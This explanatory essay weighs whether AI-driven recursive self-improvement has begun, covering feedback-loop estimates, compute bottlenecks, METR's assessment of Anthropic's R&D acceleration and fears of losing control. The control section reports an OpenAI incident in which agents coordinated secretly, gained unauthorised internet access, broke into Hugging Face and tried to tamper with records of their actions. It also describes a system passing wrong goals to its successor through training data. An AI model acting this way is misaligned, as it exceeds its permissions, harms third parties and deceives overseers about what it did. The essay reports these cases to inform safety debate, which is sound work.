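Chan and colleagues' model assumes full automation. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

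In the data, making AI methods 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points have to make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers little or no benefit then, and that it made them four times as productive by 2026, as Anthropic's staff estimated. That is a gain of about 9% per point. The staff's estimate is probably too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but was getting stronger.

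They also expect temporary "growth spurts" in the parts of AI development that are easiest to automate, such as kernels. If a kernel already runs at half the hardware's limit, research can at most double its speed. Flint runs at about 70% of the maximum speed that an M4 Pro's memory allows, so as long as it generates one token at a time, better kernels could make it at most 1.4 times as fast. Training methods have much more room to improve, but Recursive has reported little about the Eureka Machine's work on them.

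### The compute bottleneck

A shortage of chips may limit research even if AI systems can supply plenty of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. If AI systems could sustain expert-level work over that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But these AI researchers would also need chips to test their ideas.

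A laboratory with enough chips to test 100 ideas a day can test only 100, whether it has 100 researchers or 20 million. Economists would call research labour and computing power complements here, because more of one helps little without more of the other. They would be closer to substitutes if the additional researchers could choose ideas more carefully or get the same information from smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the self-improvement loop dies out if labour and computing power are strong enough complements.

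The evidence doesn't settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Much depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, Chan and colleagues say, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient methods wouldn't help, because they make the largest training runs more efficient as well as the experiments.

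Small experiments can miss important ideas. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, brings much larger gains at high levels of training computation than at low ones. An automated search that tested only tiny models might therefore have rejected it.

Some work also takes a fixed amount of time. The largest training runs can last three months or more, so a laboratory can fit at most about four into a year if each depends on the last. A laboratory can avoid this wait by improving an existing model after pretraining, as Recursive did with Flint 1.1, but nobody knows how much improvement that can produce.

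### Where recursive self-improvement begins

People who accept all of this evidence may still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. On the gradual view, it already has. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* states that some version of the loop "already operates today", citing AI companies' reports that AI speeds up their research.

The best outside evidence for this view is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times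 the earlier one instead of 2 times, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The estimate is rough. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Anthropic's August estimate of a less than twofold speed-up was closer to METR's than it sounded. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic put the central figure just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

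Anthropic's researchers use Claude to develop the next Claude, so a better model directly improves the system that makes its successor. Recursive's account of Flint does not include this kind of feedback.

Others reserve the term for a loop that runs without people. The researcher Yang told Der Spiegel that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, and would divide that goal into smaller tasks by itself. Anthropic also reserves the term for full automation, according to Cunningham and colleagues. On this definition, recursive self-improvement has not happened yet. The Next Web (2026) reported that Jack Clark put the chance of it happening at 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028.

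Salvaggio's evidence for the closed-loop view comes from an experiment in the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the agents' attempts. The agents could set up experiments, but they made poor use of feedback and did not start over when an approach had clearly failed. This is a tougher test than a speedrun, because the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question. Most of the work Recursive describes involves optimizing a given score, and success at that doesn't show that a system can decide what evidence it needs.

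A scale may be more useful than a single dividing line. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a proposal by researchers in China for five levels of self-improvement, with people leading development at the lower ones. On the gradual view, Flint may belong on such a scale if making it improved the Eureka Machine at all. It does not count as recursive self-improvement on the closed-loop view, because people set its goals.

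### The fear of losing control

Some people worry that humans will lose control of AI systems as they withdraw from the work. Chan and colleagues argue that people would lose both the opportunity to find problems in these systems and the expertise to fix them. A system with the wrong goals could also pass them on to its successor, for instance through its choice of training data, and people who looked only at the successor's test scores might not notice. Chan's co-authors include Jeff Clune, one of Recursive's founders, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

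Their main example of the danger is an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 of the company's agents were supposed to work separately on security tests. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. The incident shows that agents can evade their operators' control even without recursive self-improvement. It makes it harder to assume that people would catch a research system that tried to corrupt its successors, though it is not evidence that a system would do so.

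AI research itself also shows warning signs. In September, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

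*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites critics, including the AI researcher François Chollet, who argue that diminishing returns or more basic limits will prevent AI from rapidly outgrowing human understanding. Chan and colleagues themselves accept that AI could speed up safety research too, and that it might surpass people in a few narrow fields long before it does in general, which would leave more time to respond.

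Human oversight can weaken even if a system like the Eureka Machine never improves itself. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they oversee their AI research systems and how they decide to use them more widely. Under their proposal, whether the strictest rules apply to a company would depend on how good its AI is at AI research, so a company could face them even if it released only models as small as Flint.
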